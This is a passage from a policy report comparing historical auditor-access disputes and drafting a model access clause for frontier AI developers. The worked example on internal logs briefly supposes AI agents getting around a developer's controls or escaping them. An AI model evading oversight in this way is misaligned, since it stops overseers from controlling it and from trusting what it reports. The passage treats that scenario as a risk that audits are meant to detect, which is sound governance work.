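- If it is unsure what the ruling covers, if a regulator is still investigating, or if it suspects a violation that nobody is investigating, it must consult the data-protection regulators and seek their cooperation.
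- The regulators must respond within a reasonable time. If they do not answer, or do not object, the competition authority may carry on.

This rule is a good answer to a claim that oversight belongs to another channel. The regulator with the expertise keeps its authority over its own law, but it cannot block another regulator's investigation by failing to reply. GAO never had a comparable rule to use against the CIA.

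Cooperation has limits even inside the EU. Some AI systems are part of very large online platforms, which the Commission also supervises under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the authorities should coordinate, exchange views regularly and take account of each other's fines. But they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

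### Between governments with no duty to cooperate

The *Meta* procedure depends on a shared law, a shared court and a duty to cooperate, which the United States, the EU and Britain do not have in common. The German and Irish authorities apply the same data-protection law, and one court can correct them both. The US Commerce Department has no duty to answer a letter from the AI Office, and Britain's duty of sincere cooperation ended when it left the EU.

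Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The provision refers to "regulatory authorities", which may exclude the UK AI Security Institute because it tests models but is not a regulator.

Competition authorities in different countries often ask merging companies for a waiver that lets the authorities discuss confidential evidence with each other. A frontier developer could sign a similar waiver so that the AI Office and the British institute could compare results and avoid repeating the same dangerous tests. This would save the company time and needs no treaty. But a developer has little reason to sign if one evaluator has found something that another has missed.

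Neither arrangement would make one government accept another's findings. A German authority can reasonably defer to an Irish decision because both authorities must obey the same European law. The Commission would be unwise to defer to an American test whose method and standard are secret, and American officials might be equally wary of a European evaluation that Article 92 allows the Commission to keep confidential. Each would need to know what the other had tested, and with what access, before relying on the result.

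The deadline in the *Meta* procedure would be easier to adopt. Governments that do not trust each other's conclusions could still promise to give notice before restricting a model the other is evaluating, and to answer within a fixed number of days when asked whether an export rule bars access. Washington would give up little by promising this, since it could still refuse access. China accepted much more in its 2022 audit protocol, but only after Congress had threatened Chinese companies with a trading ban. The EU has made no comparable threat over access to American models.

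## What ended the disputes, and how an AI access clause should be written

The nine disputes below lasted from a few months to half a century, measured roughly from the first refusal to a settlement.

| Dispute | Ground of refusal | Who decided | Cost of refusing | Years to settle | Result for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO and the CIA, from 1961 | Other overseers; secrecy | The CIA, then OLC, then the intelligence director | None a court could impose | 50, and only in part | Limited access |
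| State regulators and telephone companies, from 2006 | National security | Congress | State penalties, which Congress blocked | 2 | No access |
| GAO and Vice President Cheney, from 2001 | GAO lacked authority | A federal court | A lawsuit | Under 2 | Case dismissed |
| Justice Department inspector general and the FBI, from 2010 | Secrecy laws | OLC, then Congress | Critical letters to Congress; a spending rule | 6 | Nearly full access |
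| Pandemic inspector general and the Treasury, from 2020 | Another watchdog; limits of remit | OLC | None | Under 1 | Lost two programmes |
| GAO and six agencies over DOGE, from 2025 | Who had asked; litigation; sensitivity; silence | Each agency | A critical report | Unsettled | Partial records from four |
| OLAF and the European Central Bank, from 1999 | Independence; other controls; secrecy | The Court of Justice | Annulment of the bank's decision | 4 | Access, with restrictions the bank must justify |
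| EU auditors and the European Central Bank, from about 2016 | Limits of remit; secrecy | The two institutions | Public criticism | 3 | Supervised reading, by agreement |
| PCAOB and China, from 2007 | Secrecy; sovereignty; China's own supervision | China, then the PCAOB under a new statute | A trading ban, from 2020 | 15 | Inspections |

Auditors got most of what they wanted in four disputes: those with the FBI and China, and both with the European Central Bank. They lost the three disputes that ended fastest.

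### Four explanations

The best evidence that explicit wording matters comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In July 2015 it concluded that a spending rule left the secrecy laws intact, but nine months later it concluded that a more explicit rule overrode them. The office, the agency and the records were the same, so the new wording probably explains the change.

The wording of the access clause explains much less in other disputes. GAO's right of access covers every federal agency, yet the SBA and the VA ignored its requests without disputing the statute. Congress made foreign audit firms subject to PCAOB inspection in 2002, but the PCAOB could not get access to the files in China for twenty years. The EU's auditors gained access to the European Central Bank's reading room without any change to the clause. Better wording seems to help when the body refusing access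 accepts that the law binds it but disputes what the law means.

Disputes ended sooner when someone outside the audited body decided them, but who decided was a weaker guide to who won. The judge in *Walker v. Cheney* took ten months to dismiss GAO's case, and Congress took about two years to shut out the state telephone regulators. The CIA mostly judged its own refusals, and its dispute lasted decades. An insider can also rule for the auditor, as OLC did in 2016. In 2014 an SEC judge rejected the Chinese audit firms' defence, but the SEC still ended up requesting papers through China's regulator. An outside decision-maker is most useful when it has clear jurisdiction and a rule that favours access. The Court of Justice had both when it made the European Central Bank justify each restriction on OLAF.

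A heavy penalty clearly changed the result only in China. No American court could give orders to the Chinese government, so Congress had to penalize refusal heavily. The other three successful auditors had no comparable threat. Under the 2014 spending rule, the DEA gave way within days, but the FBI, in the same department, held out, and its lawyers believed it was acting lawfully. A frontier developer that must obey the courts of the country where it operates is more like the European Central Bank than the Chinese government, unless its own government has told it to refuse.

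Political backing is the explanation that comes closest to fitting all the successes. Congress backed the PCAOB and the Justice Department's inspector general. The European Commission sued on behalf of OLAF, with support from the Parliament and the Council. The EU's auditors appealed to politicians seven months before their agreement, but there is little evidence that this influenced the bank.

An auditor's sponsors also influence what it attempts. Hinton testified in 2001 that almost 90 percent of GAO's staff time directly supported congressional requesters. He expected no major change at the CIA without substantial support from Congress, including the intelligence committees. But the CIA had cited those committees as the other channel for oversight when it refused GAO, so they had little to gain from a competitor.

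The CIA case fits this explanation badly, because GAO had sponsors. John Glenn, who introduced the 1987 bill, chaired the Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee. In 2006, Senators Akaka and Lautenberg offered a similar bill and Representative Bennie Thompson prepared one in the House, according to the Congressional Record. None of these bills became law. Saying that the sponsors were too weak makes the explanation circular if the only measure of a sponsor's strength is whether the auditor won. And in the telephone dispute, Congress sponsored the companies.

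Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of four causes that often occurred together, but they do suggest how to draft an access clause. Legislatures pass access laws when the auditor has powerful political allies, but the auditor uses those laws years later, when the allies may be out of office. The clause should therefore trigger consequences automatically, as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act did with its countdown to a trading ban.

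### Remit and access

The model clause below is for a national legislature. A state would have to change some of it, for reasons given in the worked example.

> The auditor may examine any activity by which the developer trains, tests, secures, releases or internally uses a frontier model, regardless of who pays for the activity or what contract it is done under.

This remit lists activities because remits defined in other ways have failed. The FBI put part of its counterterrorism work off limits to GAO after the government moved the positions for that work to the intelligence budget. The European Central Bank relied on "operational efficiency", a phrase its statute does not define. The pandemic inspector general lost jurisdiction over two programmes because of the words "this Act".

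The auditor's remit also goes beyond the developer's own safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as relying on companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. An auditor who can check only the company's framework, as in the federal bill's compliance audit, may miss a risk that the company left out of it.

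> The developer must give the auditor access to all records, systems and staff that the auditor reasonably considers necessary, despite any other law or any contract, unless a statute names auditors under this Act and limits their access.

The override copies the approach Congress took for inspectors general in 2016. It adds a reference to contracts because a private company could otherwise promise a customer confidentiality and then cite that promise as a reason to deny the auditor access.

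The words "reasonably considers" let the auditor decide first what is necessary, a decision that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act in practice leave to the developer. The change could encourage requests as broad as GAO's for files on Manuel Noriega, so the developer needs somewhere to object. Listing specific documents in the clause would prevent some arguments. The list in A. 11636, a bill before the New York State Legislature, covers everything a developer has submitted to the state's oversight office and unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. A good clause would include both a list like this and the general right of access.

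An override this broad would also reach confidential legal advice, so the legislature may want to write in an explicit exception for it. The exception should cover the advice but not the underlying facts. Otherwise a developer could withhold alarming test results by sending them to its lawyers first.

### Other overseers

> The developer may not refuse to provide records because another overseer exists. It may offer that overseer's work instead of records only if the overseer holds the same records, certifies in writing what it examined, when, for what purpose and with what result, and lets the auditor read its review.

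The CIA could point to many other overseers. By 2001 they included the two intelligence committees, an inspector general and a presidential advisory board, according to Hinton. But GAO wanted to examine the CIA's basic management, and the CIA never had to show that any other overseer had examined it.

The certificate must include dates and purpose because an auditor that defers to another in good faith can still leave something unchecked. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO deferred to the board's inspector general and so never checked whether DOGE staff had improperly accessed systems in March 2025. Under the clause, GAO could have read the inspector general's review once it existed and decided whether anything remained to check.

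### Reasons, precautions and review

> Within ten working days of a request, the developer shall either deliver the material or have a named officer state in writing what it is withholding and why. If the developer does not respond in that time, it will be treated as having refused the request.

For nine months, the SBA avoided giving GAO any reason. Other agencies told GAO that they lacked the authority to answer its questions about DOGE, according to the Daily Herald. An auditor who gets that answer still doesn't know who has the authority, so an AI access clause should require a named officer to find out.

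Delay is costly even when the records eventually arrive. GAO's analysts complained to NOTUS that longer delays made every audit more expensive. Any written request from the auditor would start the deadline in this clause, whereas the 20-day deadline in GAO's statute starts only with a formal letter from the Comptroller General.

Sensitivity justifies precautions in proportion to the risk, such as cleared staff or supervised reading on the developer's premises, but not refusal of access. The precautions must still let the auditor keep enough notes to support its findings.

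The European Central Bank and the PCAOB both found supervised reading workable enough to include in their agreements. According to GAO's DOGE report, quoted by FedScoop, GAO had a "long history of reaching successful accommodations" over sensitive information with the CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC. Those agencies still refused, so the clause requires precautions instead of relying on goodwill. The line about notes rules out the blanket bans on note-taking that the Illinois law allows. The notes could stay in a safe at the developer's offices.

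Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. Limiting access to a smaller team is easy to accept, but the AI summary is riskier because a developer that controls the summarising system could influence what the auditor learns.

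> Either side may take a disputed request, refusal or precaution to a reviewer who has no stake in the developer, the auditor, or any contract or earlier review involved in the dispute. The reviewer shall inspect the material privately, require the party resisting access to justify its position, and decide within 30 days.

OLC ruled on access to its own department's files, and Anthropic alone decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could read. The FRONTIER Act has the Under Secretary of Commerce rule on redactions. That is a clear improvement, but the Commerce Department might have tested the model or signed the contract in question. A federal judge, or someone a judge appoints, would be safer. Judges already inspect withheld government records privately in freedom-of-information cases.

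Thirty days is short but not unrealistic. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that challenges an emergency suspension of its model would get a hearing and a decision within 30 days, and the Commerce Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A company should be able to justify withholding a file in the time the government would get to justify suspending a model.

The clause should also let both the auditor and the attorney general apply to the reviewer. The attorney general can sue a company to enforce the law without the standing problem that defeated GAO in *Walker v. Cheney*.

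### Disclosure and penalty

> The auditor shall report what it requested and did not receive, the ground the developer gave, and what the auditor therefore cannot conclude. The developer may not redact this statement, except for details that are themselves classified.

GAO's DOGE report is the model here. METR had a similar right at Anthropic. Of the two American texts, only the FRONTIER Act explicitly requires such a statement, and only from an IVO.

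> A developer that disobeys the reviewer shall pay a daily fine, set as a share of its revenue, until it complies. An audit that lacks important evidence because of an unlawful refusal does not satisfy the annual audit requirement.

A fixed fine takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is 0.005 percent of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would come to about 1.8 percent over a year, which a company might still pay to protect a lead over its rivals. For the smallest company that must hire an IVO, a year of the same daily fine would take more than a fifth of annual revenue.

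Invalidating the audit may be more useful than the fine. It removes the advantage that the silent SBA had over the Treasury's more cooperative payments bureau. It also means that, after a refusal, the developer's board would have to explain why the company had no valid audit.

For most companies, a court order should be enough. A ban on new releases, like the ban that led China to change its position, should be used only against a developer that ignores both a court order and months of fines, because it would hurt customers who had no part in the refusal.

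### A request for internal logs

Suppose a very large developer runs an unreleased model internally. Its auditor asks for six months of logs to check whether AI agents ever got around the company's controls. The developer replies that a tenth of the logs concern a classified contract and that a federal agency has already reviewed the rest.

| Question | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, with an IVO | Model clause, as federal law |
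|---|---|---|---|
| Are internal logs covered? | The developer decides first; probably yes | The developer decides first; almost certainly yes | The auditor decides first; yes |
| What happens to the classified tenth? | The contracting agency decides; the auditor probably gets nothing | The contracting agency probably decides; cleared staff might read it | The reviewer decides; cleared staff read it on site, or the auditor gets an unclassified index |
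| What happens to the rest? | The auditor is entitled to the logs, but only the attorney general can sue over a refusal | The IVO is entitled to the logs, and a court can order the developer to hand them over | The auditor gets the logs in ten working days, or a certified review of the same logs |
| Who learns of any gap? | Perhaps nobody outside the company | The Under Secretary, and readers of the public version | Everyone, apart from classified details |

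Under the Illinois law, the developer might first argue that the classified work is outside the audit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", as does the FRONTIER Act's. The auditor could answer that the company's own staff run the model, and that an agent escaping its controls is equally dangerous whoever the customer is. The auditor's argument seems better, but neither text settles the question.

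Even if the auditor wins that argument, it probably will not see the classified logs. A contractor may show classified material only to people who have federal clearance and need it for authorised work. The Illinois Act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so the developer must still obey those rules. If the contracting agency refuses, the auditor receives nothing from that tenth of the logs.

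The other nine tenths should be easier. The Illinois law has no exception for records that a federal agency has seen. Its deemed-compliance rule would not help the developer either, because one agency's review is not a designated federal standard. But if the developer still refuses, the auditor has no procedure for compelling access. It can complete a narrower audit, or resign and lose the client. An employee who knows the company is breaking the law could tell the attorney general, and the Act protects that employee from retaliation.

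State officials might never notice, because no state body has an explicit right to the full report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would do better. The bill explicitly covers a very large developer's internal use of its models. If a developer has deployed a model under security-related confidentiality, the bill lets it postpone the public report as long as it gives the report to the Under Secretary immediately. The sponsors therefore considered secret deployments and chose to delay publication rather than exempt the work from assessment.

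The IVO could also subcontract the classified tenth to an organisation with cleared staff, while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. But the IVO's access clause lacks the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If a court or OLC reasoned as OLC did in 2015, the specific secrecy rules would prevail over the general right of access, and the contracting agency could refuse the subcontractor access. The IVO would then have to state in its report what had not been assessed.

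The bill contains no rule about another agency's earlier review. The developer could refuse a repeat review by arguing that it is not "reasonably necessary", and the IVO could refer the refusal to the Attorney General. A judge would probably side with the IVO unless the earlier review had covered the same question, but the bill sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

Under the model clause, the developer has ten working days to produce the certificate. If the agency certifies that it tested the model's usefulness in cyberattacks but never looked for agents evading controls, its review had a different purpose, and the developer must hand over the logs. The developer must also hand them over if the agency will not certify anything because its testing programme is secret.

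Cleared auditors read the classified tenth of the logs at the developer's secure site. If the agency objects, the reviewer inspects the material and rules within 30 days. If no cleared auditor is available, an uncleared auditor gets an index showing the dates, the model version, the number of sessions and which safeguards were on, and reports that it could not check what happened in those sessions. The process should take about seven weeks if the auditor applies to the reviewer promptly.

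That timetable assumes the executive branch cooperates. Presidents claim constitutional authority over classified information, and a President might refuse to give the auditor a security clearance or challenge the reviewer's order. Congress can make that refusal visible and slow it down, but may not be able to prevent it.

### Objections

A state cannot override federal secrecy, as the worked example largely confirms. "Notwithstanding any other law" in a state statute overrides only that state's laws. A state version of the clause should require the developer to identify the federal rule it relies on, hand over everything that rule doesn't cover, ask the federal agency for permission to share the rest, and give the auditor the agency's reply. These requirements would still help, because a developer might otherwise call an entire system classified when the contract covered only one part.

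Congress could also displace the clause, as it did with the telephone investigations. The FRONTIER Act's preemption section is "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A court would give more weight to the bill's ambiguous wording than to a sponsor's summary, but the summary makes it harder to argue that existing state laws are safe from preemption. States could still make the model clause a condition of their own contracts, following Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to put audit requirements into public procurement.

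The Washington Examiner reported that industry critics have also attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. One reason to worry is that every additional auditor adds people who might lose, sell or carelessly discuss a secret, and METR's two security incidents show that attackers target evaluators. Stolen model weights would be much worse than a stolen personnel file, because the developer could never get them back.

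But the danger depends mostly on how many people see the material and how many copies leave the building. Five audit teams reading files in a supervised room may create less risk than one team with copies on its own laptops. The clause lets a developer insist on a supervised room for the most valuable files, and it could require auditors to test weights on the developer's machines. The objection therefore supports strict precautions, but it supports limiting the number of auditors only when the extra ones would learn nothing new.

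Duplicate audits also take up time. Almost a dozen people worked on the FBI's responses to its inspector general, and a small AI company might have to take engineers off safety work to answer the same question five times. The burden on auditors could be worse, since few people can audit frontier AI developers. A certified review can replace some requests. Others only look like duplicates, as when a city's fire inspector and its tax inspector both ask for a building's plans for different purposes.

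These nine cases are a small, mostly American sample, known largely because somebody complained. GAO says it gets what it needs for most of its work. Even in its inquiry into DOGE staff, not every agency resisted. Defense One (2026) reported that ten of the 25 agencies, along with the Executive Office of the President, did not respond to requests for ethics-training and financial-disclosure records.

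This selection probably makes laws and penalties look more necessary than they are, because disagreements settled informally leave no court case or testimony. But auditors who quietly give up leave no record either, so the selection could also hide cases where laws and penalties were needed. The cases are better evidence of how refusals work than of how often they happen. That is enough to justify a clause that places little burden on a cooperative developer, since most of it applies only after someone refuses. The evidence for the exact deadlines and fines is weaker, so a legislature should revise them after the first few audits.

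### One lead auditor, or shared reports

A simpler system would give one lead auditor access and have every other authority rely on its work. The developer would vet one team and answer one set of questions. The lead could bring in specialists, as an IVO can under the FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues think consortia could supply expertise that a single organisation lacks.

The weakness of relying on a lead auditor is that everyone depends on its remit and its willingness to challenge the developer. If the lead's law covered catastrophic risks but another authority was worried about fraud, the audit could leave a gap like the one in European banking supervision. A developer that pays the lead and can replace it would also have only one organisation to influence.

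Under mutual reliance, each authority would keep its right of access but read the others' reports before exercising it. This would spare the developer repeated requests, and an authority could still inspect for itself if a report turned out to be poor. The United States has a similar arrangement for federal grants. Under the Single Audit Act of 1984, one audit of an organisation serves the many federal agencies that fund it, though an agency can still pay for more work.

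A mistake in a shared report can spread to every authority that relies on it, and even a good report can become obsolete because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw them automatically when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act goes partway by requiring an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

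The New York bill would add a useful check by having a verifier report whether the developer's statements to the public or to any government body are inconsistent with the verifier's findings. A single auditor might then notice if a company described the same safeguard differently in Illinois and Brussels.

Within one country, mutual reliance is the better design, with a lead auditor organising the work. The lead could run the reading room, schedule interviews and keep an index of what each team has seen, but it should not be able to refuse another authority's request. Lamoreaux's study of PCAOB inspections supports keeping a second right of access even where the local overseer is good.

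Regulators in different countries have to rely less on each other's work. An American agency and the European Commission cannot use each other's reports until each knows what the other tested and may lawfully read the results. They could begin by exchanging indexes of their tests, which would list the model version, the dates, the question and the kind of access, but not the findings. If an index showed that an American test had covered cyberattacks but not internal use, the Commission could ask the developer only for what was missing.
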